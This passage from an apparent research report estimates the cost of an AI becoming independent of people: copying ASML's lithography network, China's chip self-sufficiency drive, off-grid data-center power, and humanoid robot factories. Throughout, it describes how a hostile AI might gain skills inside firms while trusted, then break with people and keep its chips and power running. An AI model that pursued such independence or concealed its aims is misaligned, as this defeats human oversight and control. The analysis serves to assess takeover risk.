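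An imitator should pay less, because it knows the design works. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), by the economist Edwin Mansfield and two colleagues, examined 48 new products and found that imitating them cost, on average, about 65 percent as much as inventing them. At that rate, the research would cost €29 billion, and the total including the plant would be €47 billion, or about $54 billion.

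It could be cheaper still for an AI that had ASML's design files and needed only a few machines a year. If it needed a quarter of the plant and a third of the research, the cost would be about €19 billion ($22 billion). Both fractions are guesses, and the second depends heavily on how much of the necessary knowledge is in the files. Each additional machine would then cost perhaps $130 million, judging by ASML's profit margins.

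Lithography machines are only part of the equipment in a fab. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA together spend about $9 billion a year on research, compared with ASML's $5.4 billion. If the cost of copying a company is proportional to its research spending, copying these four would add about $90 billion to the $54 billion for lithography.

### Whether the network can be replicated

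People who think nobody could replicate ASML's network usually point to its reliance on single suppliers and the tacit knowledge of its engineers. ASML's own account supports both points. The company warns that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and rarely available from other industries, and that new employees take longer to learn as the machines become more complex. ASML itself can lose knowledge as experienced staff retire, and it has had to recover documentation and reverse-engineer parts to keep its machines from the 1990s running.

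But that program also shows that engineers can recover lost knowledge when they have a working machine to study. And 52 percent of ASML's employees have been there for less than five years and learned their jobs from experienced colleagues. An AI could do the same if it worked inside ASML before breaking with people.

ASML relies on single suppliers partly for economic reasons. It calls buying the same EUV part from several companies "economically impractical," because it sells so few machines that a second supplier would have to repeat the development work for a small share of the orders. An industry that put independence ahead of profit might pay for that repeated work. Many suppliers also exist to make the machines faster and cheaper to run, and a small closed industry could accept somewhat slower machines that cost more to run.

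An independent industry that had to replace the chips in one gigawatt of data centers every five years would need about 550 processor wafers and 3,200 memory wafers a month, on the assumptions used earlier for the reference fab. At 25 EUV exposures per processor wafer and five per memory wafer, that is about 30,000 exposures a month, or 41 an hour. One machine running nonstop at a fifth of today's rated speed could do that, and two such machines could do it with half their time set aside for repairs. A light source of roughly 100 watts would be enough, which is about what Gigaphoton's prototype achieved.

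The lower speed would make some suppliers much easier to replace than others. The laser could be far weaker than Trumpf's. A maker of mask blanks could throw away nine plates in ten, because a few chip designs a year would need only about a hundred good ones. Optics and precise positioning are the strongest barriers. A rough or misshapen mirror blurs the pattern at any speed, so the mirrors would have to be almost as accurate as Zeiss's, and the stages would still have to align each layer to within about a nanometer.

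The evidence supports the claim that replicating the network would be slow, but not that it would be impossible. Mansfield and his colleagues found that imitation took about 70 percent as long as invention. ASML needed 19 years from joining the consortium to shipping a machine for mass production, so a copy at that rate would take about 13 years. China, which cannot buy EUV machines, is now trying to build its own. AI engineers might greatly shorten the design work, but they would still have to wait for clean rooms to be built and for each set of mirrors to be polished, coated and measured. If each set takes a year, five attempts would take five years, unless the builder pays to make several versions at once.

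Existing machines would provide some of that time. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. EUV machines are newer and need much more maintenance. ASML employs around 10,000 people to support its customers' equipment. An AI that controlled a fab and a large stock of spare parts could probably keep making chips for years before it needed a new machine, if its robots could do the repairs.

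## China's drive to make its own chips

In 2014 China began a national program to build its own chip industry, and since 2018 the United States has tried to slow it by restricting what China can buy. This is the closest any project has come to testing whether a country can build a separate chip industry against outside resistance. After twelve years, China runs many fabs but still imports most of the machines inside them. In the terms used earlier, it has part of its own production but is far from a closed industry.

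### What China has spent

The central government supports the chip industry mainly through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. The finance ministry is its largest shareholder, and state banks and investment firms linked to local governments also hold shares. The fund's three rounds raised a total of 687 billion yuan (Fortune, 2024).

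Local governments also run their own funds. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, counted more than 15 in 2021 and separately estimated other state support. The figure for machines comes from SEMI, the equipment makers' trade group.

| Item | Date | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first round | 2014 | $19.5 billion | Capital raised |
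| Big Fund, second round | 2019 | $28.7 billion | Capital raised |
| Big Fund, third round | 2024 | $47.5 billion | Capital raised |
| Local funds | To 2021 | $25 billion | Capital announced |
| Other state support | To 2021 | Over $50 billion | Grants, share purchases and cheap loans |
| Chipmaking machines | 2023–2024 | $86 billion | All sales to fabs in China |

The first five rows add up to about $170 billion of state support. The true figure for 2026 must be higher, because two of the rows stop in 2021. The machine purchases overlap with the other rows. If the Big Fund buys shares in a chipmaker that then spends the money on etching machines, the same money appears in two rows. The purchases also include machines that Samsung and SK Hynix bought for their plants in China. Even so, fabs in China spent nearly as much on machines in two years as the Big Fund raised in a decade, and most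 of those machines were foreign.

Some support doesn't appear in the table. The McKinsey Global Institute describes tax rebates, cheap land, low interest rates, and electricity discounts of up to 50 percent for customers that buy Chinese chips. It considers these subsidies significant but too opaque to measure.

As export controls tightened, the Big Fund moved money from fabs toward the machines inside them. It spread its first round across many parts of the industry, a "scattergun" approach that critics blamed for waste and fraud, according to eeNews Europe. The second round concentrated on narrower parts of the supply chain, such as etching machines and test equipment, as Asia Society's *China's Big Fund 3.0* explains. The third has chipmaking equipment as a main focus and raised $20.5 billion more than first planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *China pours more money into Big Fund III*.

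### What Chinese fabs can make

Chinese factories produced 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015, according to Wang's *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (2026). Counting chips overstates China's progress, because a ten-cent chip in a washing machine counts as much as an AI processor. TechInsights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, made about 23 percent, by value, of the chips the country bought in 2023. The government had aimed for 70 percent by 2025. Li's *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (2026) includes a forecast that China will meet 66 percent of its own needs for advanced chips by 2035.

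SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, calls its most advanced process N+3. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes with N+3. A Chinese summary of the results, 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026), gives a density of 113 million transistors per square millimeter, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6, which dates from 2020. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that N+3 is 38 percent behind Intel's newest process.

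SMIC reached this density without EUV machines by turning each printed line into four. It prints lines 128 nanometers apart, coats both sides of each line with a thin film, and then removes the original line, leaving two thinner lines of film. Repeating the process gives lines 32 nanometers apart. Each repetition takes more machines and time, and small errors accumulate. Microscope images show slanted walls in the trenches that hold the chip's finest wiring.

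The processor also wastes power. Its main core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores draws 1 watt and does 20 percent more work on the same kind of calculation. Apple's core is therefore more than five times as efficient, partly because Apple has better designs. An AI that ran on chips like this processor would need more of them and use more electricity for each calculation.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that nearly 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, double the share a year earlier. SMIC made those chips on N+2, the process before N+3. A 40 percent yield is poor for a company that has to make a profit, but it would be good enough for a builder that only needed the chips.

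China has done better with memory chips. CXMT, the leading Chinese maker, supplies memory for some of Huawei's best phones, using a generation of technology that its foreign rivals introduced in 2019. Its revenue reached $17.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). A worldwide shortage had pushed up prices, so output grew by much less than revenue. Still, CXMT's revenue for the quarter was more than SK Hynix planned to spend on its M15X memory fab.

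The domestic share of equipment installed in fabs in China also rose, from 25 percent in 2024 to about 35 percent in 2025, according to Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026). The share varies widely by type of machine. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, finds that Chinese contract chipmakers run full and profitable fabs for older kinds of chip, but that China still lags in lithography, advanced measuring equipment and leading-edge production.

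### Home-made lithography machines

In July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai, Aishengna, began producing immersion lithography machines, which use a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. This technology is a generation older than EUV. SMIC uses ASML's immersion machines for its quadruple patterning. In *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, Potkin reports plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker, Hua Hong, should receive the first ones. Aishengna has registered capital of $1 billion, but it absorbed teams from two older lithography companies, so the full cost of developing the machine is higher than that.

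If a wafer needs 60 immersion exposures and each machine averages 100 an hour, a fab with 20,000 wafer starts per month needs about 16 machines. The two years' output of 25 machines would therefore equip about one and a half such fabs, or fewer if the new machines are slower. The machines also need more testing. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that making a handful of machines is very different from making ones that work reliably over thousands of wafers.

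### The attempt to copy EUV

China has never been able to buy an EUV machine. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies on people with knowledge of the project, reports that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. The prototype nearly fills a factory floor and is many times larger than ASML's machines. It produces EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

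Former ASML engineers working under false names built the lithography machine. China has offered chip experts from abroad signing bonuses that start at $420,000–700,000. The team takes parts from old ASML machines and buys others through intermediaries, including restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography parts while a camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a part successfully gets a bonus. Reuters' sources said that copying ASML's machine would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers. Even with their help, the optics remain the weakest part, because the researchers can't get mirrors like those from Zeiss.

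Langdao Silex, a startup founded in 2024 with roots at Tsinghua University, is developing the EUV light source. In October 2026 it showed a prototype in Shanghai with a stated output of just over 15 watts. The company says that 90 percent of the components are Chinese and that it needs another three to five years to bring the source to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. By the company's specifications, the laser delivers 1,000 watts to the target and a little over 2 percent of that becomes EUV light, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026).

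ASML used 250-watt sources in 2018 and now uses 500–600 watts. Langdao's source has about 3 percent of the power of a current one. With so little light, a standard ASML machine would process about six wafers an hour instead of 220. That would make it useless to a chipmaker that sells its output, but replacing the chips in one gigawatt of data centers takes only about 41 wafer exposures an hour, on the assumptions used earlier. Seven such machines could do this if they never stopped, or 14 if they spent half their time under repair. Reliability is the bigger difficulty, because Langdao lists only 100 hours of continuous operation, about four days.

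South Korean experts doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade, Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Ahn Jin-ho, who specializes in EUV at Hanyang University, thinks China may publicize prototypes to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. He says China announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago, but he has not heard of any factory using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University adds that state-funded projects need to show results and attract more money.

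Ahn's example was weaker by October than it sounds, because Aishengna had started production three months earlier. But the Koreans are probably right that 2028 is too early. The Shenzhen project grew out of an initiative that began in 2019. If copying takes 70 percent as long as inventing, as Mansfield and his colleagues found, a Chinese machine for mass production would arrive around 2032. That is later than the people on the project hope, but earlier than the Koreans' doubts suggest. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that it is "just a question of timeline".

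### The trillion-dollar estimate

The best-known estimate of the cost of chip independence, about $1 trillion, comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a report by Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) for BCG and the SIA. They considered a scenario in which every major region builds its own complete supply chain, large enough to meet its 2019 demand for every kind of chip. They estimated that this would cost $900 billion to $1.225 trillion upfront and add $45–125 billion a year in running costs. The low end assumes that each region needs one new company for each missing activity, and the high end assumes three.

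| Stage | Upfront cost, all regions |
|---|---|
| Design software and licensed designs | $10–30 billion |
| Chip design | $30–95 billion |
| Chipmaking machines | $90–275 billion |
| Materials | $15–40 billion |
| Fabs, packaging and testing | $755–785 billion |

The $1 trillion covers all countries, though people often quote it as the price of independence for one. China's share was $175–250 billion and the United States' share was $350–420 billion. Both figures count only what each country would have had to add to its 2019 industry.

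China has almost certainly invested more since then than the bottom of the range estimated for it, yet it still depends on foreign machines. This is partly because many of its investments failed, and the estimate leaves out failed investments. Demand has also grown. World chip sales were $412 billion in 2019, and McKinsey expects them to exceed $1.6 trillion a year by 2030. If the upfront cost rose in proportion, China alone would need $680–970 billion. That is probably too high, because part of the growth in sales comes from higher prices. China also spent much of its money on fabs for ordinary chips, since those were the chips it could buy machines to make.

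BCG repeated the figure of roughly $1 trillion in its 2024 follow-up. The industry now expects to invest about that much through 2030, according to McKinsey, without making any region self-sufficient.

The $1 trillion estimate is a poor guide to an AI's costs. At the midpoint, about 72 percent of it pays for fabs, packaging and testing on a scale that could supply continents with everything from phone chips to car sensors, but an AI would need only a few kinds of chip in small amounts. The rest, for design, machines and materials, is more relevant because most of it pays for research, which costs about the same no matter how few chips are made.

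Varas and colleagues also estimated the cost of a smaller goal for the United States, making only the advanced processors for critical infrastructure such as defense systems and telecom networks. This would require two or three fabs with capacities of 20,000–35,000 wafer starts per month. The fabs, which would still use imported machines, would cost $40–45 billion in private money and $15–20 billion in subsidies to build and run for ten years.

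Japan and Europe have tried versions of that smaller goal. Rapidus, which eight Japanese companies founded in 2022, licenses a process from IBM, buys EUV machines from ASML and aims to begin volume production in 2027. It has put the cost at about 5 trillion yen, or $32 billion, which is close to the price of the reference fab. The European Chips Act of 2023 aims for 20 percent of world chip production by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors warned in 2025 that the share would probably be 11.7 percent. German subsidies cover about half the announced cost of one new plant. McKinsey calculates that without a similar subsidy, a wafer from a comparable German fab would cost about $4,000 instead of $3,000. Europe can buy any machine it wants, so its difficulty is mostly price, which would matter much less to an AI that had no customers.

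### An AI in China's position

China's experience weakens the claim that an AI could not raise and spend hundreds of billions of dollars while people opposed it. China spent that much even though the United States, which supplies much of the technology, opposed it. But the opposition was narrow, since the United States and its allies withheld only the best machines and kept selling the others. China still accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. If that share holds for the full year, ASML will sell China roughly €7 billion of equipment.

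An openly hostile AI would face much harsher restrictions than China does. Governments would presumably stop all sales to it, freeze its money and try to cut off its power. It couldn't recruit ASML's retired engineers or bid for old lithography machines at auction, both of which the Shenzhen team needed. It would also have no home market, whereas SMIC gets 90.8 percent of its revenue from customers in China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026). Market sources in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026) say Beijing has been pressing Chinese AI companies to buy more local chips. Domestic sales help pay for the next generation of fabs.

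An AI's task would be easier in other ways. China's chipmakers compete so hard with one another that some of their chips sell for 25–30 percent less than identical ones from Taiwan, Europe or the United States, according to McKinsey. An AI could ignore price and accept low yields and slow machines. It might also waste less, because its copies could share everything they learned. Huawei's chip teams don't know what the others are working on, because the company keeps them apart for secrecy. Fraud would also be less of a problem if the copies had the same goals.

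More money would not necessarily speed up China's drive to make its own chips. Chinese fabs usually start initial production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, about a year sooner than American and European ones. Developing lithography machines takes far longer, even though the third round of the Big Fund raised much more than planned. An AI would have to wait just as long for the mirrors in these machines, however quickly it designed them.

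An AI that people trusted would have none of China's problems with suppliers. A company could order the machines for it, as Terafab has reportedly ordered from ASML.

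## An AI campus that generates its own electricity

A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $40 billion in 2026, and a gas plant that can power it without the grid adds about $4.4 billion. Solar panels and batteries would cost $11–25 billion instead, depending on how much the computers could slow down in bad weather. Apart from robots, these are the main costs of *owned sites*, the first level of independence. Companies are already paying for gas plants because connecting a large data center to the American grid can take years.

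### Colossus and Stargate Frontier

Colossus is a group of three data centers around Memphis, Tennessee. Musk's AI company xAI built it, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. The first opened in 2024 in an empty appliance factory, where xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in 122 days. The other two are in former warehouses. By early 2026 the three held about 770,000 chips, and their computers drew about a gigawatt, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

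Only the first of xAI's three data centers had a large grid connection. The other two ran on gas turbines at an old power station in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI bought the warehouse for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had it running eleven months later. The turbines were mounted on trailers, and Mississippi let such turbines run for up to a year without an air permit. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the site had 69 turbines by July 2026, with a total capacity of 1,775 megawatts. That was two and a half times what the computers in the two data centers had drawn in March. xAI plans to replace the turbines with a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines.

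The plant's full cost is unclear because xAI rents many of the turbines. SpaceX has agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines and to spend another $925 million on turbines through 2029. Measured AI estimates that the batteries at the three data centers are worth around $1 billion. They mainly smooth the load. When hundreds of thousands of chips start and stop a calculation together, demand jumps by 10–20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out the turbines' shafts.

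Colossus 2 is now joining the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal utility. On November 29 Musk announced the connection and said it would supply almost a gigawatt. TVA publicly welcomed SpaceX, according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026), but did not say how much power it would supply. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) points out that the only reported approval is for a load of more than 100 megawatts. Many companies likewise plan to run their own plants until they can connect to the grid, then keep them as backup.

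OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has no grid connection. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* that its computers will draw 1.4 gigawatts, supplied by more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 megawatts each. In September they expected the campus to start operating very soon. In November Texas gave the power supplier, VoltaGrid, a permit for up to 620 engines, according to Thomas (2026) in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. VoltaGrid's earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. OpenAI's better-known Abilene site is a weaker example because its ten turbines have a capacity of only 361 megawatts, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers.

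Such campuses are still uncommon. Holbrook and colleagues expect about three gigawatts of computers in the United States to run on their own power plants by the end of 2026. They also count firm equipment orders for another 75 gigawatts, so the number should rise quickly.

### What a gigawatt of data center costs

Estimates of the cost per gigawatt differ partly because some people count only the power that reaches the computers, while others count everything the site draws. The research group Epoch AI estimates that cooling and electrical losses at a typical American site add about 14 percent to the power the computers use. The gigawatt in the reference base includes these, so about 880 megawatts reach the computers.

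*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein, an investment research firm, put the cost of data center capacity at around $35 billion per gigawatt in late 2025, while Nvidia gave $50–60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was looking ahead to more expensive chips. A later estimate, for Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, is $47 billion per gigawatt (Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus is $48.7 billion for 1.29 gigawatts of computers, which works out to $33 billion per gigawatt drawn (Heffernan's *Musk and Colossus*, 2026).

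Epoch AI's model of a typical site gives yearly costs, which we can use to estimate the purchase price of the computers. The site costs about $13 billion a year if the computers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. At 8 percent interest, an owner pays 39 percent of the purchase price each year over three years, or 19 percent over seven. The $6 billion difference in yearly cost is therefore about 20 percent of the price. This puts the computers and their network at about $30 billion per gigawatt of computing, or $26 billion per gigawatt drawn.

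The building, cooling and electrical equipment add about $14 billion to the cost. Bernstein's breakdown implies nearly $15 billion. Holbrook and colleagues write that developers' costs commonly exceed $20 million per megawatt when they include a power plant, which accounts for about $5 million of that. The property firm JLL gives $11.3 million per megawatt, but that figure excludes AI-specific equipment, according to *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*.

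| Part of a one-gigawatt data center | Cost |
|---|---|
| AI chips (about 500,000) | $16 billion |
| Rest of the servers | $5 billion |
| Network | $5 billion |
| Electrical equipment | $6 billion |
| Cooling | $3 billion |
| Building, land and other items | $5 billion |
| Total | $40 billion |

The total could reasonably be from $35 billion to $47 billion, and the split between its parts is a rougher estimate. The split uses Bernstein's estimate, reported by the blog Techflie (2025), that chips account for about 39 percent of the total, and general industry averages for the other parts.

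An AI might avoid some of this cost. Much of the price of the chips is Nvidia's profit, which an AI with its own fab would not have to pay. Reusing old buildings can also save money. By xAI's own accounting, building Colossus 2 in a warehouse cost $2.7 million per megawatt, compared with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million. But xAI leases much of its equipment, so the comparison may overstate the savings.

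A campus with customers can pay for itself quickly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rents about 325,000 of Colossus's chips for $1.25 billion a month. At the cluster's average power per chip, that is about $35 billion a year per gigawatt of computing. A new campus earning at that rate would recover the cost of its data center and power plant in about a year and a half, not counting running costs. As long as people are willing to rent the chips, an AI's owners have a strong reason to build the sites the AI would need.

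### How often the computers need replacing

Epoch AI's central estimate of the yearly cost of owning the computers is 24 percent of their price, which corresponds to a life of a little over five years at 8 percent interest. If the computers last five years, the owner of a one-gigawatt site has to replace a fifth of them each year, including 100,000 AI chips, for about $5 billion. That is more than the one-time cost of a gas plant. Replacements would cost nearly $9 billion a year if the computers lasted three years, and less than $4 billion a year if they lasted seven.

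These are commercial lifetimes, and companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more calculations with the same electricity. An AI with no competitors could keep its old chips until they broke. If 10 percent failed each year, it would need 50,000 new chips in the first year to stay at full size.

The building, cooling and electrical equipment last longer. If they need replacing every 15 years on average, this adds about $1 billion a year.

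### Gas turbines, engines and fuel cells

Sixteen of the turbines planned for Southaven produce 35 megawatts each. A constant one-gigawatt load would need 29 of these running at all times, plus spares to cover repairs. If each turbine is available 95 percent of the time and they break down independently, a campus with 33 turbines would have at least 29 available 97.7 percent of the time. With 36, it would have enough 99.97 percent of the time and be short of power for about three hours a year. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects aim for 99 or 99.9 percent.

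The 36 turbines have a total capacity of 1.26 gigawatts, 26 percent more than the load. Larger turbines use less fuel but need more spare capacity. Three 400-megawatt turbines could carry the load, but the campus would need five, totaling two gigawatts, to have three available 99.9 percent of the time.

The investment bank Lazard's annual cost comparison, *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), cites quotes of $2,400–2,600 per kilowatt for new combined-cycle plants, which use the turbines' waste heat to make more electricity. Plants with small turbines are simpler, but buyers pay extra for fast delivery. At $2,500 per kilowatt, the 36 turbines would cost $3.2 billion installed. Batteries on the scale of those at Colossus would raise this to about $4.2 billion. Holbrook and colleagues put a typical off-grid plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, or $4.4 billion per gigawatt drawn.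 Their estimate is more reliable because it comes from real projects.

The main turbine manufacturers are sold out until after 2030. GE Vernova, one of the largest, has about 100 gigawatts of orders and was aiming to produce 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026, according to Orrerie's *The Power Bill*. A buyer in a hurry can take over someone else's place in the queue. One buyer who did this paid 16 percent more than the original price, or 46 percent more with all costs included. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* says one developer ordered $1.25 billion of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generation product. New manufacturers can't quickly fill the gap with their own designs, because a new turbine takes seven to ten years to develop, according to TBPN Digest (2026).

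Gas engines have relieved much of the turbine shortage. They burn gas in cylinders, as a truck engine burns diesel. Utilities rarely compete for them. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders from off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. INNIO, which makes the engines for Frontier, expects to raise its output from 3.5 gigawatts in 2025 to around 10 gigawatts a year by 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) write that getting around the shortage proved far easier than many had feared.

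About 265 of Frontier's engines could supply a gigawatt as reliably as the 36 turbines, with 13 percent spare capacity. Frontier has about a third more capacity than it needs, if its cooling and losses are typical. That larger margin is probably a better guide, because engines also need scheduled overhauls and can produce less power in hot weather.

Fuel cells produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. They cost more per kilowatt than turbines but pollute less, which makes permits easier to get. Their output changes slowly, so they need supercapacitors (devices that store and release small amounts of energy very quickly) to follow the sudden jumps in an AI data center's load.

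All these machines need a steady supply of gas. One Texas campus has a contract for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 megawatts of engines, so a gigawatt needs about 200 million cubic feet a day. At the 2026 price of roughly $3.60 per thousand cubic feet, that costs about $260 million a year, or about 5% of the $5 billion a year for new computers.

### Solar panels and batteries

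A solar farm needs no fuel, but its maximum output has to be several times the load it serves. Lazard assumes that panels average 27 percent of their maximum output in California, 22 percent in Texas and 18 percent in the mid-Atlantic states.

A one-gigawatt campus uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day, and battery losses raise the amount it must generate to about 26.6. At a site as sunny as California, each gigawatt of panels produces 6.5 gigawatt-hours on an average day, so 4.1 gigawatts would be enough if every day were average. If winter output is a third lower, the campus needs 6.2 gigawatts of panels on a normal winter day. Eight gigawatts would leave enough extra to recharge the batteries after a cloudy spell.

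The batteries have to cover winter nights of about 15 hours, which takes 15 gigawatt-hours. Now suppose there are three dark days in a row, each with a third of the normal winter sun. The panels produce 11.5 gigawatt-hours on each of these days, 12.5 less than the campus uses. The batteries therefore have to supply:

15 + (3 × 12.5) = 52.5 gigawatt-hours

Losses raise this to about 57 gigawatt-hours, enough to run the campus for more than two days without any sun. A real design would use many years of hourly weather records, but the result for a desert site should be similar.

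Lazard's lowest costs for solar power imply a price of around $1,300 per kilowatt of panels, including installation. Batteries cost perhaps $250 per kilowatt-hour in the United States, where tariffs have pushed prices up. At those prices the panels would cost $10.4 billion and the batteries $14.3 billion, or about $25 billion in total, which is more than five times the cost of the gas plant. If batteries cost half as much, the total would be about $18 billion.

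Most of that money pays for power on a small number of days. A solar farm with five gigawatts of panels and 17 gigawatt-hours of batteries would cost about $11 billion. It could run the campus at full power on an average day, at about 80 percent on a normal winter day, and at less than a third on a dark one. A company would be reluctant to accept these reductions, because losing even 5 percent of a year's computing would cost well over $1 billion at the rent Anthropic pays. An AI without customers might accept them and do less computing on cloudy days.

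Short circuits are another difficulty. A circuit breaker detects a short circuit by the surge of current it causes. Turbines and engines can supply five to ten times their normal current, but inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries, supply only 1.2–2 times theirs. On a campus that relied entirely on inverters, the surge might be too small to trip the breakers. Large spinning machines called synchronous condensers could solve this by supplying the extra current.

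So far, large data centers with a lot of renewable power usually keep another power source too. Google's campus in the Texas Panhandle will have more than a gigawatt of wind, solar, batteries and gas, according to *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* (Patel, 2026).

### Nuclear power

Lazard bases its estimate for nuclear power on two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the most recently finished in the United States. Together they cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or $16,000 per kilowatt. The second began operating in 2024, about ten and a half years after workers poured its first concrete. It cost about 30 percent less than the first, so later reactors might be cheaper. Several companies are developing small modular reactors, which Lazard expects to start up in 2030 or later.

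A reactor usually shuts down for several weeks every 18 to 24 months to refuel. An off-grid campus would therefore need a second reactor or a complete backup plant. One 1.1-gigawatt reactor at Vogtle's price, with a gas plant for backup, would cost about $22 billion. In return, the campus could store years of nuclear fuel on site, because a reactor of this size uses about 25 tonnes a year.

The table compares the options for a constant one-gigawatt load. Each $1 billion equals $1,000 per kilowatt of load. The last column gives the power plant's share of the campus's total cost.

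| Power source | Installed capacity | Wait for new equipment | Fuel | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | 1.26 GW | Past 2030 from the main makers, or less at a premium | Constant gas supply | $4.4 billion | 10% |
| Gas engines | 1.13 GW or more | Shorter than for turbines | Constant gas supply | About $4.4 billion | 10% |
| Solar, full power in almost all weather | 8 GW and 57 GWh of batteries | Perhaps two to three years | None | $25 billion | 38% |
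| Solar, slower in winter | 5 GW and 17 GWh of batteries | Perhaps two years | None | $11 billion | 22% |
| Nuclear with gas backup | 1.1 GW, plus the backup plant | About ten years | New fuel every 18–24 months | $22 billion | 35% |

Even the most expensive option costs less than the data center it powers. A company in a hurry will choose gas, but an AI preparing to do without people might pay $7–20 billion more for solar.

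### What an off-grid campus still needs from others

A gas-powered campus depends on a pipeline that someone else can shut off. One large tank of liquefied gas, holding 160,000 cubic meters, would supply a gigawatt of power for about 17 days. Trucks can deliver compressed gas, but that gas also has to come from a supplier. Even a welcome customer can wait months for a pipeline. The one for Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle plans in New Mexico, was due in August 2026 but did not have an approved route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

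The machines also wear out. Some gas engines need a partial overhaul after 20,000 hours of running, or about two and a half years. A campus with 265 such engines would need about two overhauls a week. Turbines need new blades, which have to withstand gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and only a few foundries can cast them. A campus could stockpile parts for several years, but replacing blades indefinitely would require those foundries and the nickel alloys they use.

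Every campus also needs transformers and switchgear to deliver power at the right voltage. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is becoming more of a bottleneck than the generators, partly because the data centers need it too. Buyers of large transformers often wait two years or more.

The larger solar farm would need at least 13 million 600-watt panels and cover about 190 square kilometers, more than three times the area of Manhattan. Tesla's Megapack, the battery used at Colossus, stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours, so the farm would need roughly 14,600 of them. If they lasted 15 years, nearly 1,000 would need replacing each year. The inverters contain power chips that have to be made in a fab.

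Still, a solar campus would fail much more slowly than one that runs on gas. A gas-powered campus would shut down within weeks of losing its pipeline. A solar campus without spare parts would gradually lose panels, batteries and inverters, but could keep some of its computers running for many years. This advantage matters only if nobody attacks the campus, since its size would make it easy to find and hard to defend.

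Public opposition has delayed some of these plants. The developer of Project Jupiter withdrew its plan for gas turbines after 7,155 public comments and switched to fuel cells, but in August the New Mexico Supreme Court put the new permit on hold. The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued over unpermitted turbines at Southaven. The U.S. Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the lawsuit threatened national security because the military uses AI models that run at Colossus. An AI that a government relied on could get similar protection, at least until the government saw it as a threat.

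People also do nearly all the work of building and maintaining these plants. At peak construction, a large gas plant needs about one worker for every two megawatts, or 500 for a gigawatt. Many of these workers have scarce skills. For example, the United States has only 10,200 boilermakers, who assemble the high-pressure parts of combined-cycle plants. Gas engines don't require boilermakers, but they do require electricians, who are also needed to build the data center. The million robots in the reference base would far outnumber the workers at such a site, but they would have to be able to do these jobs.

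## Humanoid robot factories

One million humanoid robots, the number in the reference base, would cost about $30 billion at $30,000 each, roughly as much as the reference fab. Factories to build and replace them would add $5–26 billion, depending on how quickly the owner wanted the fleet. The robot estimate is weaker than those for fabs and power plants because nobody yet sells a $30,000 humanoid that can do industrial work all year.

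### Output and prices in 2026

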